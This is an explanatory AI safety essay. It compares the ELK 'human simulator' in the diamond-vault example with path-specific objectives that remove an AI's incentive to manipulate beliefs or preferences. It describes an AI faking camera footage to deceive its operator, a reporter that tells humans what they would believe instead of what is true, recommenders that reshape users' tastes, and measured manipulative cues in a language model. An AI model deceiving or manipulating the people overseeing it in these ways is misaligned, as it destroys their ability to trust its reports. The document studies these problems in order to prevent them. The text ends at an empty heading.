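# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge and the human-belief variable that objectives against manipulation need

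## The question and the ideas it rests on

Two areas of AI safety research depend on how an AI system represents what a human believes. One aims to get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than the people questioning them, and the other aims to build AI systems that have nothing to gain from manipulating people. Both problems arise when an AI guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the doors, lights and cameras while a human operator elsewhere watches a screen. The AI can change where the diamond ends up. It can also change what the operator thinks has happened to the diamond, because the operator sees the vault only through a camera, which the AI can move or cover, or whose feed it can replace with old footage.

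*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) used such a vault to introduce the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK research aims to build an AI that reports the state of the diamond rather than the operator's opinion of it. The two differ when the diamond is gone but the footage looks fine. Research on objectives against manipulation aims to build an AI that gains nothing by changing the operator's opinion. Such an AI might still change that opinion as a side effect, but it would never choose an action in order to change it.

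"Manipulation" here is narrower than influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and a person's autonomy, and treats deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. Looping old footage onto the screen would be deception. Showing the operator an open vault door and letting them draw the conclusion would be rational persuasion, though it might change their belief just as much.

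### World models, causal graphs and interventions

An AI's world model is the part that represents how things are and predicts what will follow from the AI's actions. The AI uses it to choose between actions such as locking a door and dimming a light. People use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to models of physical dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. In the vault example from Christiano and colleagues, the world model takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches over many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would judge to be good. If a sequence involves tampering with the camera, the model has to reflect the tampering somewhere in its workings to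 predict the footage correctly once the camera stops showing the room.

Some theory supports the expectation that capable systems have world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue from a theorem that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must encode one in its internal state. That result concerns the environment as a whole. Whether the model has a separable part for one person's opinion is a further question, probably an empirical one.

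A causal graph is a drawing of what depends on what. Each thing that can vary gets a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second depends on the first. A simple graph for the vault has two routes:

- action → diamond → screen → operator's belief → reward
- action → camera → screen → operator's belief → reward

The last arrow assumes that the operator scores the AI's work. No arrow runs straight from the diamond to the reward, because the operator can base the reward only on what they believe about the diamond. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) builds its account of ELK around missing links of this kind. It calls a variable latent for someone who does not observe it directly, and points out that developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on a variable that is latent for them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey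 and colleagues, 2021) has a similar graph for a content recommender, in which the posts it shows affect a user's opinions and the opinions affect the user's clicks. An AI can have a reason to influence someone's opinion when its actions affect that opinion and the opinion affects its reward.

The node for the operator's belief is a belief variable, which is a quantity that represents what a particular human believes about some proposition. A researcher can draw one in a graph, but finding one inside an AI is harder, and the graph does not guarantee that the AI contains one. Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true causal model of the environment from the agent's subjective model, but they assume in their proofs that both contain the same variables.

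An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, and everything downstream then follows. Everitt and colleagues, using the causal framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, define it as replacing the function that normally determines the variable with a constant. This cuts the arrows coming into the variable and leaves the rest of the model alone. Suppose that a technician wires a recording of the diamond into the operator's screen. The operator's belief changes, and the diamond stays where it was. Pearl's notation marks the difference between seeing a value and setting it:

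P(diamond safe | screen shows diamond) can be much higher than P(diamond safe), but

P(diamond safe | do(screen shows diamond)) = P(diamond safe).

The picture is good evidence about the diamond unless someone has set the picture by hand, in which case it is no evidence at all.

### Reading information out of a network, and finding out whether the network uses it

Inside a neural network, the world model consists of arithmetic. For each input the network computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and these numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to read off some piece of information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the linear version as

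ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *W* and *b* are numbers that the training adjusts, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. For the vault, a researcher could run the predictor on many scenarios, ask the operator after each one whether the diamond is safe, and fit a probe that recovers the operator's verdict from the activations.

High accuracy would show that the verdict is readable from the network. But Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may succeed by picking up something merely correlated with its target. In the vault, the operator's belief is an obvious candidate. If the operator was right in every scenario, "the operator thinks the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is safe" have identical labels, so the data can't show which of them the probe has found. A powerful enough probe can also be accurate because of its own flexibility. The usual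 check is to refit it on random labels and see how far its accuracy falls.

Even a probe that has found the right information does not show that the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this on a network that counts black shapes in a picture. The network cuts the picture into patches, processes them together, and takes its answer from an extra summary position. Huang and Chang ran it on a picture with two shapes and on the same picture with one shape removed, then copied activations from the first run into the second. Copying the middle-layer activations of the shape present in both pictures changed the answer from one to two, although a probe could recover the count only poorly from such activations. The same kind of probe did best in the final layers, where it was right more than 90 percent of the time, but copying the shape's activations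 there did not change the answer. The network is small and the pictures are artificial, but the experiment is strong evidence that how well a probe can read information from activations need not match their effect on the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar with a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate components. Only 12 of the 100 components best aligned with the probe were also among the 100 that the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing components on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing components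 found only on the probe's list flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The direction the probe had found did affect the model's answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which components mattered most to those answers. This result comes from one probe at one layer of one model.

Tests of use are interventions inside the network. One, which Barez and colleagues describe under the name amnesic probing, deletes the readable information and watches for a change in behaviour. If *w* is the direction the probe reads, the test replaces *h* with

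*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which leaves nothing along that direction. The other is the copying method of Huang and Chang, known as activation patching. Neither is foolproof. Behaviour may survive a deletion because the network holds the same information elsewhere, and a clumsy deletion may damage something unrelated.

The distinction has a practical consequence for the vault that none of these papers draws. A readable copy of the operator's opinion is enough for looking the opinion up. But to hold the opinion fixed inside the AI, so that the AI's forecast of its reward no longer responds to changes in it, somebody would have to fix the copy that the AI uses to make the forecast, because fixing a copy the forecast doesn't use would have no effect.

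### What "the operator believes" can mean

The phrase covers at least three things, and the vault can tell them apart.

Suppose the AI considers a plan to take the diamond away and leave a glass replica on the pedestal, but never carries it out. If someone gave the operator the predicted footage and the list of planned actions, the operator would conclude that the diamond is safe. This conclusion is the operator's belief if shown, the sense of belief that matters in ELK. ELK adds a component called a reporter to the predictor to answer questions. The reporter may turn out to be a human simulator, which answers with what the human "would believe if they saw that video and action sequence", as Christiano and colleagues put it. The belief if shown is the same in any two situations that the operator has no way of telling apart. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe two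 worlds that produce the same footage, one with the diamond in place and one with it stolen, and the human simulator gives the same answer in both.

Now suppose the AI carries out the plan, and a guard notices the replica and phones the operator, who then believes the diamond is gone. This is the actual belief, which is what the human in the situation will in fact believe given everything they see and hear. Here it contradicts the belief if shown, because the phone call was not in the footage. Definitions of deception tend to rely on the actual belief. Under the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another only if the second ends up with a false belief, and the definition identifies that belief from the second agent's behavior.

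The default belief is what the operator would have believed had the AI taken some chosen default action, such as leaving everything in the vault alone. There would then have been no replica and no telephone call, and the operator would have continued to believe, correctly, that the diamond was safe. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses values of this sort to train a recommender that gains nothing from changing its users' preferences. *Agent Incentives* uses the word "default" differently. There, the user's opinion under "default" circumstances is the opinion with no intervention on the posts, which makes it an actual belief.

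Let *B* be the operator's belief, *a* the AI's action and *ā* the default action. The actual belief is then *B*ₐ and the default belief is *B*_ā, the same variable in the same graph under two different actions. The belief if shown, *b*(*v*, *a*), is a function of the footage and the actions the operator reads about, whereas in *B*ₐ the action is a cause of the belief, whether or not the operator ever hears of it. All three beliefs coincide when the AI takes the default action and the operator sees the footage, knows what the AI did and learns nothing else. An experiment run only under these conditions could not show which of the three a network represents.

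Two related ideas should be kept separate from all of these. The first is preference. The operator believes that the diamond is safe and also wants it to be safe. An AI with a reason to influence the operator could change the belief by faking the footage, or change the preference by persuading the operator that diamonds are not worth guarding. The second method leaves the operator correctly informed about where the diamond is. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt mention beliefs, preferences and political views together as things that it may be unethical for a system to influence systematically, but their recommender experiment is about preferences, so applying its lesson to beliefs takes an extra step.

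The other concept close to the human's belief is a belief about the human. An AI could represent that the operator is an expert without representing anything about what the operator thinks of the diamond tonight. Experiments can easily contain both kinds of belief. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) included both in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a critique of attempts to find a language model's knowledge with probes. The text they gave models describes a character called Alice as an expert at judging film reviews, and also states her belief that a particular review is positive.

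Research on ELK and research on manipulation share some authors. Sebastian Farquhar co-wrote the paper on path-specific objectives and the critique of knowledge probes. Tom Everitt co-wrote the path-specific objectives paper and the 2026 causal treatment of ELK by Friedl and colleagues. None of these papers argues that the human belief in the two problems is the same variable, so anyone making that claim has to put it together from separate results.

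If an AI's world model contains a representation from which a human simulator could read the operator's opinion, is that the same representation an objective against manipulation would have to hold at its default value, so that the AI gains nothing by changing it? An experiment or theorem bears on this question to the extent that it establishes whose belief the representation follows; whether that belief is the person's actual one, a default one, or the one they would hold if shown the evidence; whether the network uses the representation; and whether anyone can change it without moving the diamond.

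## A recommender trained to gain nothing from changing its users' preferences

A recommendation system rewarded for each click can earn more by learning what its users like or by changing what they like into something easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives to reward a recommender only for the first. Other proposals for discouraging manipulation include training on short horizons and penalising deception as defined in a formal game. The path-specific proposal is the clearest about what someone would have to find inside a world model, because it works by picking out a variable for the person's state of mind and setting its value.

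### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues want to remove any incentive for a recommender to change its users' preferences, because penalising only changes for the worse would require somebody to specify which preferences are worse. They call a part of the environment delicate when it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate actions can easily cause harm through it.

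State can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of its values, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may forbid a reward, as when an agent would profit from moving the price of an asset it trades. Designers may also leave a variable alone because another system relies on it to measure performance. And a reward may be impossible to enforce. If the delicate state is the machinery that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may escape the penalty for doing so.

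The reason matters when the delicate state is a belief. People disagree about which preferences are better, but almost everyone would agree that a true belief about the diamond in the vault is better than a false one. The difficulty is enforcing that standard, because an operator whom the AI has fooled will not penalize it for fooling them.

Removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if the state being protected is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. Their metaphor is a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives rough handling. They also compare it to a website that makes users type out a command before it deletes their files, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop a thief. Their method suits states that are vulnerable to deliberate attack but unlikely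 to be harmed by accident.

They hypothesize that political beliefs are fairly stable because most people can think critically and are exposed to many conflicting influences. The vault operator's beliefs about the diamond are probably less stable, since almost everything they know about it comes from one camera.

### Testing a graph for a control incentive

An agent has a control incentive over a variable when it could raise its expected reward by changing that variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the formal definition in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable, and the other affects the world in every other way. If the first copy affects the agent's reward, the agent has a control incentive over the variable.

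In symbols, let *U* be the total reward, *X* the variable, and *X*_d the value that *X* would have had if the decision had been *d*. The agent has a control incentive over *X* if, for some *d*,

E[*U* with *X* set to *X*_d | what the agent observes] ≠ E[*U* | what the agent observes]

under every optimal policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

A causal graph can rule out an incentive without anyone calculating these expectations. *Agent Incentives* by Everitt and colleagues proves that, for an agent that makes a single decision, a graph allows a control incentive over *X* if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through *X*, to the reward. The graph allows the incentive if at least one choice of numbers for the graph produces it. A path therefore shows that the incentive is possible, but not how strong it would be.

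In the recommender's graph, such a path runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the recommender cannot change them, so it has no control incentive over them. An older test, from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), checked only whether an agent would benefit from being able to set a variable, not whether it could influence that variable. By that standard, a chess program has an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation even if it has no way to cause it, as *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) pointed out.

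Designers can break the path by removing one of its two arrows. They can do little to stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can change the reward. Carey and colleagues suggested rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks it actually gets. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a general method.

### Scoring an action with the default value put in

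The method first splits the state of the environment into a delicate part *Z* and a robust part *S*. In the recommender, *Z* is the users' tastes, and *S* includes how loyal they are to the service. Each part can influence the other at the next step, and both can influence the reward.

Leaving *Z* out of the reward function would not be enough. A recommender rewarded for each click gets no direct reward for users' tastes, but it still gains by changing them because tastes affect clicks.

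The designers next choose a default action *ā* and work out *Z*_ā, the value that the delicate state would have taken under it. They then compute the total reward for the action under consideration, *a*, with *Z* set to *Z*_ā at every step. Farquhar and colleagues write the resulting score as

*U*_{π, *Z*_ā, *a*}(ε),

where π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards and ε stands for all the chance factors. The same ε appears in both calculations, so *Z*_ā describes the same users on the same day, with only the action changed. The robust state responds to *a* as usual, and it also responds to *Z*, which now has its default value.

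The name comes from Judea Pearl's path-specific effects, which measure the influence of one variable on another along chosen routes only. The path-specific effect of choosing *a* over *ā* is

*U*_{π, *Z*_ā, *a*}(ε) − *U*_{π, *ā*}(ε).

The second term is the same for every *a*, so dropping it does not change which action is best. In the graph, the calculation deletes the arrows to *Z* from the action and from *S*, and keeps the arrows from *Z* to *S* and to the reward. No path from the action to the reward then runs through *Z*, so by the theorem the agent has no control incentive over *Z*.

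A comment on Armstrong and Gorman (2021), *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of this kind of method, supplies an example with easy numbers. A site lines up five posts, and the user either clicks through to the next one or leaves. A post about cats gets a click with probability 0.5. A post about pandas gets one with probability 0.4, but a user who clicks on the first panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. The expected numbers of clicks are

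- cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97
- pandas: 0.4 × 5 = 2.

A click-maximising recommender shows pandas. If the user's opinion of pandas is set to what it was before the first post, each panda post gets a click with probability 0.4, the expected total for pandas falls to about 0.66, and the recommender shows cats instead. It still chooses posts to get clicks, but it no longer tries to change the user's taste to get more clicks later.

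### Which default, and how to estimate it

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate the delicate state under the default.

| Method | Value put in for *Z* | What the designers need | Version in the recommender simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What *Z* would become if a trusted policy were acting | A simulation of the whole system | Tastes under random recommendations |
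| State baseline | What a simple rule says *Z* will become | Knowledge of how *Z* tends to change by itself | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |
| Fixed state | What *Z* is at the start | A record of *Z*, and little expected change | Tastes at the start of training |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as rules of thumb. If the designers use the value of *Z* that the agent's own policy leads to, the result is ordinary training, and the incentive remains.

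Whichever method the designers choose, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. They can easily violate this requirement, for example by training a click predictor on users who have already read a long run of the recommender's posts. Its estimate of their "original" tastes then reflects the recommender's influence. Carey and colleagues suggested training the predictor on people who had each seen only one post. This would leave much less data to train on, according to the comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post.

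Another drawback of a fixed state is that it can keep a person from changing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied agents that score everything by a person's initial state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by his initial preferences is to expose him forever, although he would lose interest if the AI stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The AI has no control incentive over Bob's later preferences, because they don't enter its score. It keeps him a conspiracy theorist as a side effect of giving him what he wanted at the start.

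Fixing a belief at its starting value seems even worse than fixing a preference, because preferences can reasonably stay the same for months, but beliefs should change when the facts do. If the vault's owner moves the diamond and tells the operator, an AI trained with a fixed state would plan as though the operator hadn't been told. A policy baseline would include the news, because the owner would also have told the operator under the default action.

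### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the objective in an environment small enough to check every score by hand. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person standing on it blocks the agent. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short path. The person's position is the delicate state.

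An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 0 + 10 = 10. Farquhar and colleagues judge its behaviour with an "oracle" score that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives the agent −1. This score represents what the designers care about but could not have written down in a realistic case, so the agents do not train on it.

The path-specific agent scores its plans with the person's position fixed where it is now. The plan to barge and then take the short path scores 0, because the calculation still has the person on the path at the second step. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it. Its oracle score is also 1.

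Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short path, because the scoring holds fixed the person's position at the time of each new decision, and that position was now "river". The agent's average reward rose to 1.43 and its average oracle score was 0.9. After an accident, the short path also has the higher total oracle score, −11 + 10 = −1, compared with −10 for the long path.

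Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often what designers want. It is more concerning when the delicate state is a belief, because the objective removes the AI's reason to create a false belief but not its reason to exploit one that already exists. An AI that had misled the operator by accident would treat the false belief as given at its next decision and could then take advantage of it.

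### The recommender simulation

The larger experiment uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. A table *W* gives the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article, and a list *g* records how loyal each type of user is, which determines how often they turn up. When a recommender shows someone an article, users of that type become more interested in its topic, whether or not they wanted the article. Good recommendations also make users more loyal. Farquhar and colleagues treated *W* as delicate and *g* as robust, reasoning that a service may try to win loyalty by being good but should not try to alter people's tastes.

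The recommenders are small neural networks that learn in two ways at once. Each one adjusts itself to predict the current click, without accounting for how the article it shows today changes the user later. Every ten steps, a second procedure called population-based training replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This procedure can favour a recommender that has made its users more predictable, even though nobody designed it to. Krueger and colleagues found that adding it made recommenders more accurate and also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, so a recommender seems to need to predict fairly well before it can benefit from changing its users.

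Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the second procedure. When the procedure compares recommenders to decide which to copy, it now sets *W* to its default value, so a recommender gets no credit for shifting its users' tastes. They ran 2,000 steps of training with 100 random seeds and measured how far *W* had moved from its starting point.

Users' tastes drifted less by the end with any of the three baselines than under ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and the extra computation lengthened training by less than 15 percent.

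Krueger and colleagues' remedy moves each recommender to a different set of users at every step so that it cannot benefit from changes it has caused. Farquhar and colleagues found that this slowed the drift at first and increased it later. The swapping also made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

Users' tastes still drifted under the path-specific objective, although it removed the incentive to change them. They drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random, because in this simulation any article makes people keener on its topic. This makes the users' tastes unstable by the definition above.

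The experiment is good evidence that the modified score does what the theory predicts. But it is weak evidence about real users, because the designers wrote the rule for how tastes change, could read every entry of *W* exactly, and could run the rule forward to find the default. All of these would be much harder with a person's beliefs.

### Fixed in the scoring, free in the world

The objective fixes *Z* only in the calculation of the score. The agent's action still affects a real person, whose preferences or beliefs may change a great deal. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) separately defines an "impact incentive" as an agent's tendency to influence something whether or not it gains by doing so. A path-specific objective can remove the control incentive over a belief and leave an impact incentive in place.

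For beliefs, this is partly good. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change someone's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them, and that the first is often preferable because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. An AI with a reason to keep the operator's beliefs constant might hide a burglary, while an AI indifferent to those beliefs has no such reason to hide it, but also no special reason to mention it.

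A recommender that is indifferent to changing its users' preferences is safe only to the extent that those preferences are stable. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an example can disprove stability and that proving it looks hard. They imagine users for whom the most interesting content, given their current view of the world, would also radicalise them. A recommender could then radicalise these users while selecting content only for how interesting they would find it.

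In a recent study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, an AI judge looked for manipulative cues in a language model's conversations about public policy. It found them, most often as appeals to fear, in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when the researchers had explicitly steered it towards manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they had not. These figures don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and the model may have had an incentive to persuade even without the explicit steering. But they suggest that designers should not assume an AI will leave people's beliefs alone merely because nobody told it to manipulate them.

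### Beliefs that come in bundles

To use the objective, somebody has to draw the causal graph and decide what counts as one variable. Farquhar and colleagues list this as one obstacle, because it is often unclear how to divide reality into variables. Armstrong and Gorman show what can go wrong.

In the paper's example, an AI chooses opponents for a new player of a mobile game, and its reward is the amount the player then spends on weapons. The player loses to a stronger opponent and wants to buy the weapon that opponent used. The designers want to stop the AI from distorting the player's ranking of the weapons, so they calculate its reward as if the ranking had never changed.

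This works if the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns the same about sword fighting from either opponent, and only the ranking of the swords differs. With that ranking held fixed, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword and gains nothing by showing off the flashier one.

The method can fail if the flashy item is a mace instead of a sword. A player who watches a mace in use starts to learn how to fight with one, so their skills change along with their ranking. Because the two always change together in the AI's data, the AI may conclude that the ranking drives purchases, in which case the method works. But it may equally conclude that the skills drive purchases. Fixing the ranking then doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps promoting the mace. Some players may have learned to use the mace without coming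 to prefer it, but they will be rare and possibly odd, such as an artist who buys it for its looks. The AI would be planning for everyone based on those few.

The developers of the incentive framework replied that the absence of a control incentive had never meant safety from side effects, and they renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger was worse than side effects, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, since a path through the player's skills was always open. But it seems right as a warning to anyone who wants to use the method. Carey and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the lack of an incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy.

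The vault has the same problem. Suppose the designers fix the operator's belief that the diamond is safe but overlook their belief that the camera works. An AI could still gain by strengthening the operator's trust in the camera, if that trust makes the operator less likely to send somebody to check.

### Observing the state and computing the default

The designers also have to observe the delicate state, at least in part, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs. In their simulation, *W* was a table in the computer's memory, but a language model has no labelled table of its user's opinions.

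Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, made a similar substitution inside language models, on the models' own reports. By copying activations between runs, they found a few directions that control a model's answer, its confidence and its caveats. They then clamped the report by reference to what the model would have reported in a context without pressure to misreport. This is encouraging for the idea of putting a counterfactual value into a network. But the variable here is the model's report, not a human's belief, and they show only that their directions are sufficient to control it. Other directions might control it too, so a procedure that fixed a network's representation of a human's belief along one set of directions could miss a second copy of that representation.

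Even with perfect observation, experiments on people cannot in general measure the path-specific effect over more than one time step. Suppose the AI opens the vault door. The open door affects the reward directly, and it also affects what the operator believes. The score combines the direct effect of the open door with the beliefs the operator would have had if the door had stayed shut, as it would by default, and no operator can experience both cases. A simulation can run both with the same chance factors and combine them, provided its model of the operator is right. Outside a simulation, the designers need further assumptions, and their estimates may be inaccurate.

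The last obstacle is deciding what to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. They treated users' tastes as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence loyalty, and a critic of addictive apps might well disagree.

### What the objective requires of a belief variable

Before anyone looks for a belief variable, the reward must depend on the AI's action through some path that bypasses the operator's belief. In the simple graph of the vault, every path from action to reward runs through that belief. If the training procedure fixes the belief, every action gets the same score and the AI has no reason to guard the diamond. Another path could be added, such as a scale under the pedestal, though the AI might then tamper with the scale.

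The following requirements for beliefs come from applying Farquhar and colleagues' formula, and the objections to it, to a belief. Farquhar and colleagues do not give such a list.

1. The variable must refer to the actual person whose belief affects the reward. If it represents what somebody would conclude from the footage alone, a misleading telephone call to the operator can still raise the AI's score.
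2. It must be separable from the rest of the state. The procedure has to change the operator's belief about the diamond while leaving the diamond, the door and the camera as the AI's action would leave them.
3. Somebody must be able to compute its value under the default action, for the same person in the same circumstances, without using anything that the AI's real action has affected.
4. Somebody must be able to recompute its downstream effects. Once the default belief is in place, the forecast of what the operator will do, and of the reward that follows, has to change accordingly.
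5. It must leave no part of the belief outside. If related beliefs, or a second copy of the same one, still carry the AI's influence to the reward, the AI can gain by changing those.

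## The diamond vault and the reporter that simulates a human

The human simulator is the best-known case in ELK research of an AI working out what a person believes. Christiano and colleagues introduced it with their diamond vault, the SmartVault, to show how training an AI to answer questions could go wrong. They describe the simulator in enough detail to identify whose belief it computes, where in the AI the computation happens and what depends on the result. These details determine whether the simulator could supply the belief variable that a path-specific objective needs.

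### Training a reporter on questions people can answer

The SmartVault is full of sensors and machinery that its owner does not know how to combine against a clever thief. An AI operates them instead, using its world model, the predictor, to forecast what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor first inferring what is happening in the vault, then extracting the frames that the camera would record. The reporter is a second output that branches off between these two stages. It answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using what the predictor has inferred about the vault.

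Nobody knows the right answers in the cases that matter most, so the owner cannot train the reporter on them. The obvious plan is to train it on easier cases. A weak AI runs the vault, and people look at each video and list of actions and answer questions about what happened. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. The owner hopes that a reporter that learns to answer these questions correctly will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow what it is doing.

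### Two ways to fill in a person's picture of the vault

To see how this plan could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. They don't expect a real AI to be this tidy, but they want a training method that works however the AI thinks, so one simple case in which a method fails is enough to rule it out.

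The predictor makes a forecast in three steps:

1. It sets the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions to their known values.
2. It computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, given those values.
3. It reads off the probabilities for the second part of the video.

Any tampering that affects the footage has to show up in the second step.

A person has a different net, with nodes for things like where the diamond is and whether the camera works. They watch the whole video, read the list of actions, infer probabilities for all their nodes, and answer from the nodes the question is about.

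The direct translator computes each of the person's nodes from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the person has a single node for the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's node to match. It uses the person's concepts but not their way of drawing conclusions from a video.

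The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, including its predicted part, from the predictor. It runs the person's own inference on them and answers from the result. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, describes it as a map that translates the observations correctly and then fills in everything else as a human would. The translator gives every node in the person's net the value the person should believe, while the simulator gives each node the value they would believe.

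### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose the operator thinks that there is a 10 percent chance of a theft, and that a thief has a 1 percent chance of faking the footage so that it still shows the diamond. If there is no theft, the footage always shows the diamond. When the operator sees the diamond on the screen, the probability they give to its being safe is

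0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999.

Suppose also that the operator is right about ordinary plans, so the predictor's net contains the same probabilities for them. Both reporters then give 99.9 percent when the video shows the diamond and 0 when it shows an empty pedestal.

Now take a plan in which the AI reads one location in the computer's memory over and over. This looks harmless to the operator, but the predictor has learned that it corrupts the camera's software. For this plan, the predictor gives theft a probability of 95 percent and gives a thief a 99 percent chance of successfully faking the footage. The predicted video shows the diamond in place. The direct translator's probability that the diamond is safe is

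0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05.

The simulator has only the operator's probabilities to work with, so it still gives 0.999.

| Plan | Predicted video | Direct translator: diamond safe | Human simulator: diamond safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Diamond on pedestal | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary | Empty pedestal | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated memory reads | Diamond on pedestal | 5% | 99.9% |

### Why training cannot separate them

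People can label the ordinary plans correctly, and the two reporters give the same answers on those plans. Any score that depends only on the answers is therefore the same for both, so training produces whichever reporter is easier to learn. Friedl and colleagues later formalized this ambiguity in theorems about causal models.

Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. Suppose somebody mislabels the plan with the memory reads as "safe". Under a common scoring rule, a reporter's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label, so the translator's loss is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 and the simulator's is about 0.001. If the reporters were otherwise equal, one such mistake among thousands of correct labels would give the simulator the better score. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator is in a sense the correct way to produce the labels, since they came from people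 watching videos.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" nonetheless treats labelling mistakes as the smaller problem. If a reporter needed only 10,000 training examples, designers could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They could also penalise a reporter only when its answer is unambiguously worse than an alternative, and could train another AI to point out how a person might have misjudged a video. Even if every label were correct, the reporter that answers honestly and the one that simulates a human would still perform equally well in training.

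Labels from someone who knows more than the viewers seem more promising. A trusted insider could run the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then write the labels. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The insider exploits flaw 9, but a viewer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this viewer gets the answer wrong. Another reporter could reason more thoroughly with the same human concepts, check for all 100 flaws and match the insider's labels. It would fail only on tampering that relies on something no human knows. If designers then use AI to teach people more science, a reporter can simulate the better-informed people.

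Another option is to reward reporters for being simple or fast, but this may not rule out the simulator. Although the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, the size of that model depends only on people, whereas the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in each large square, and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each object, while the simulator needs only people's rules of thumb for how objects behave. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be both simpler and faster than the translator.

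### Whose belief it is, and where

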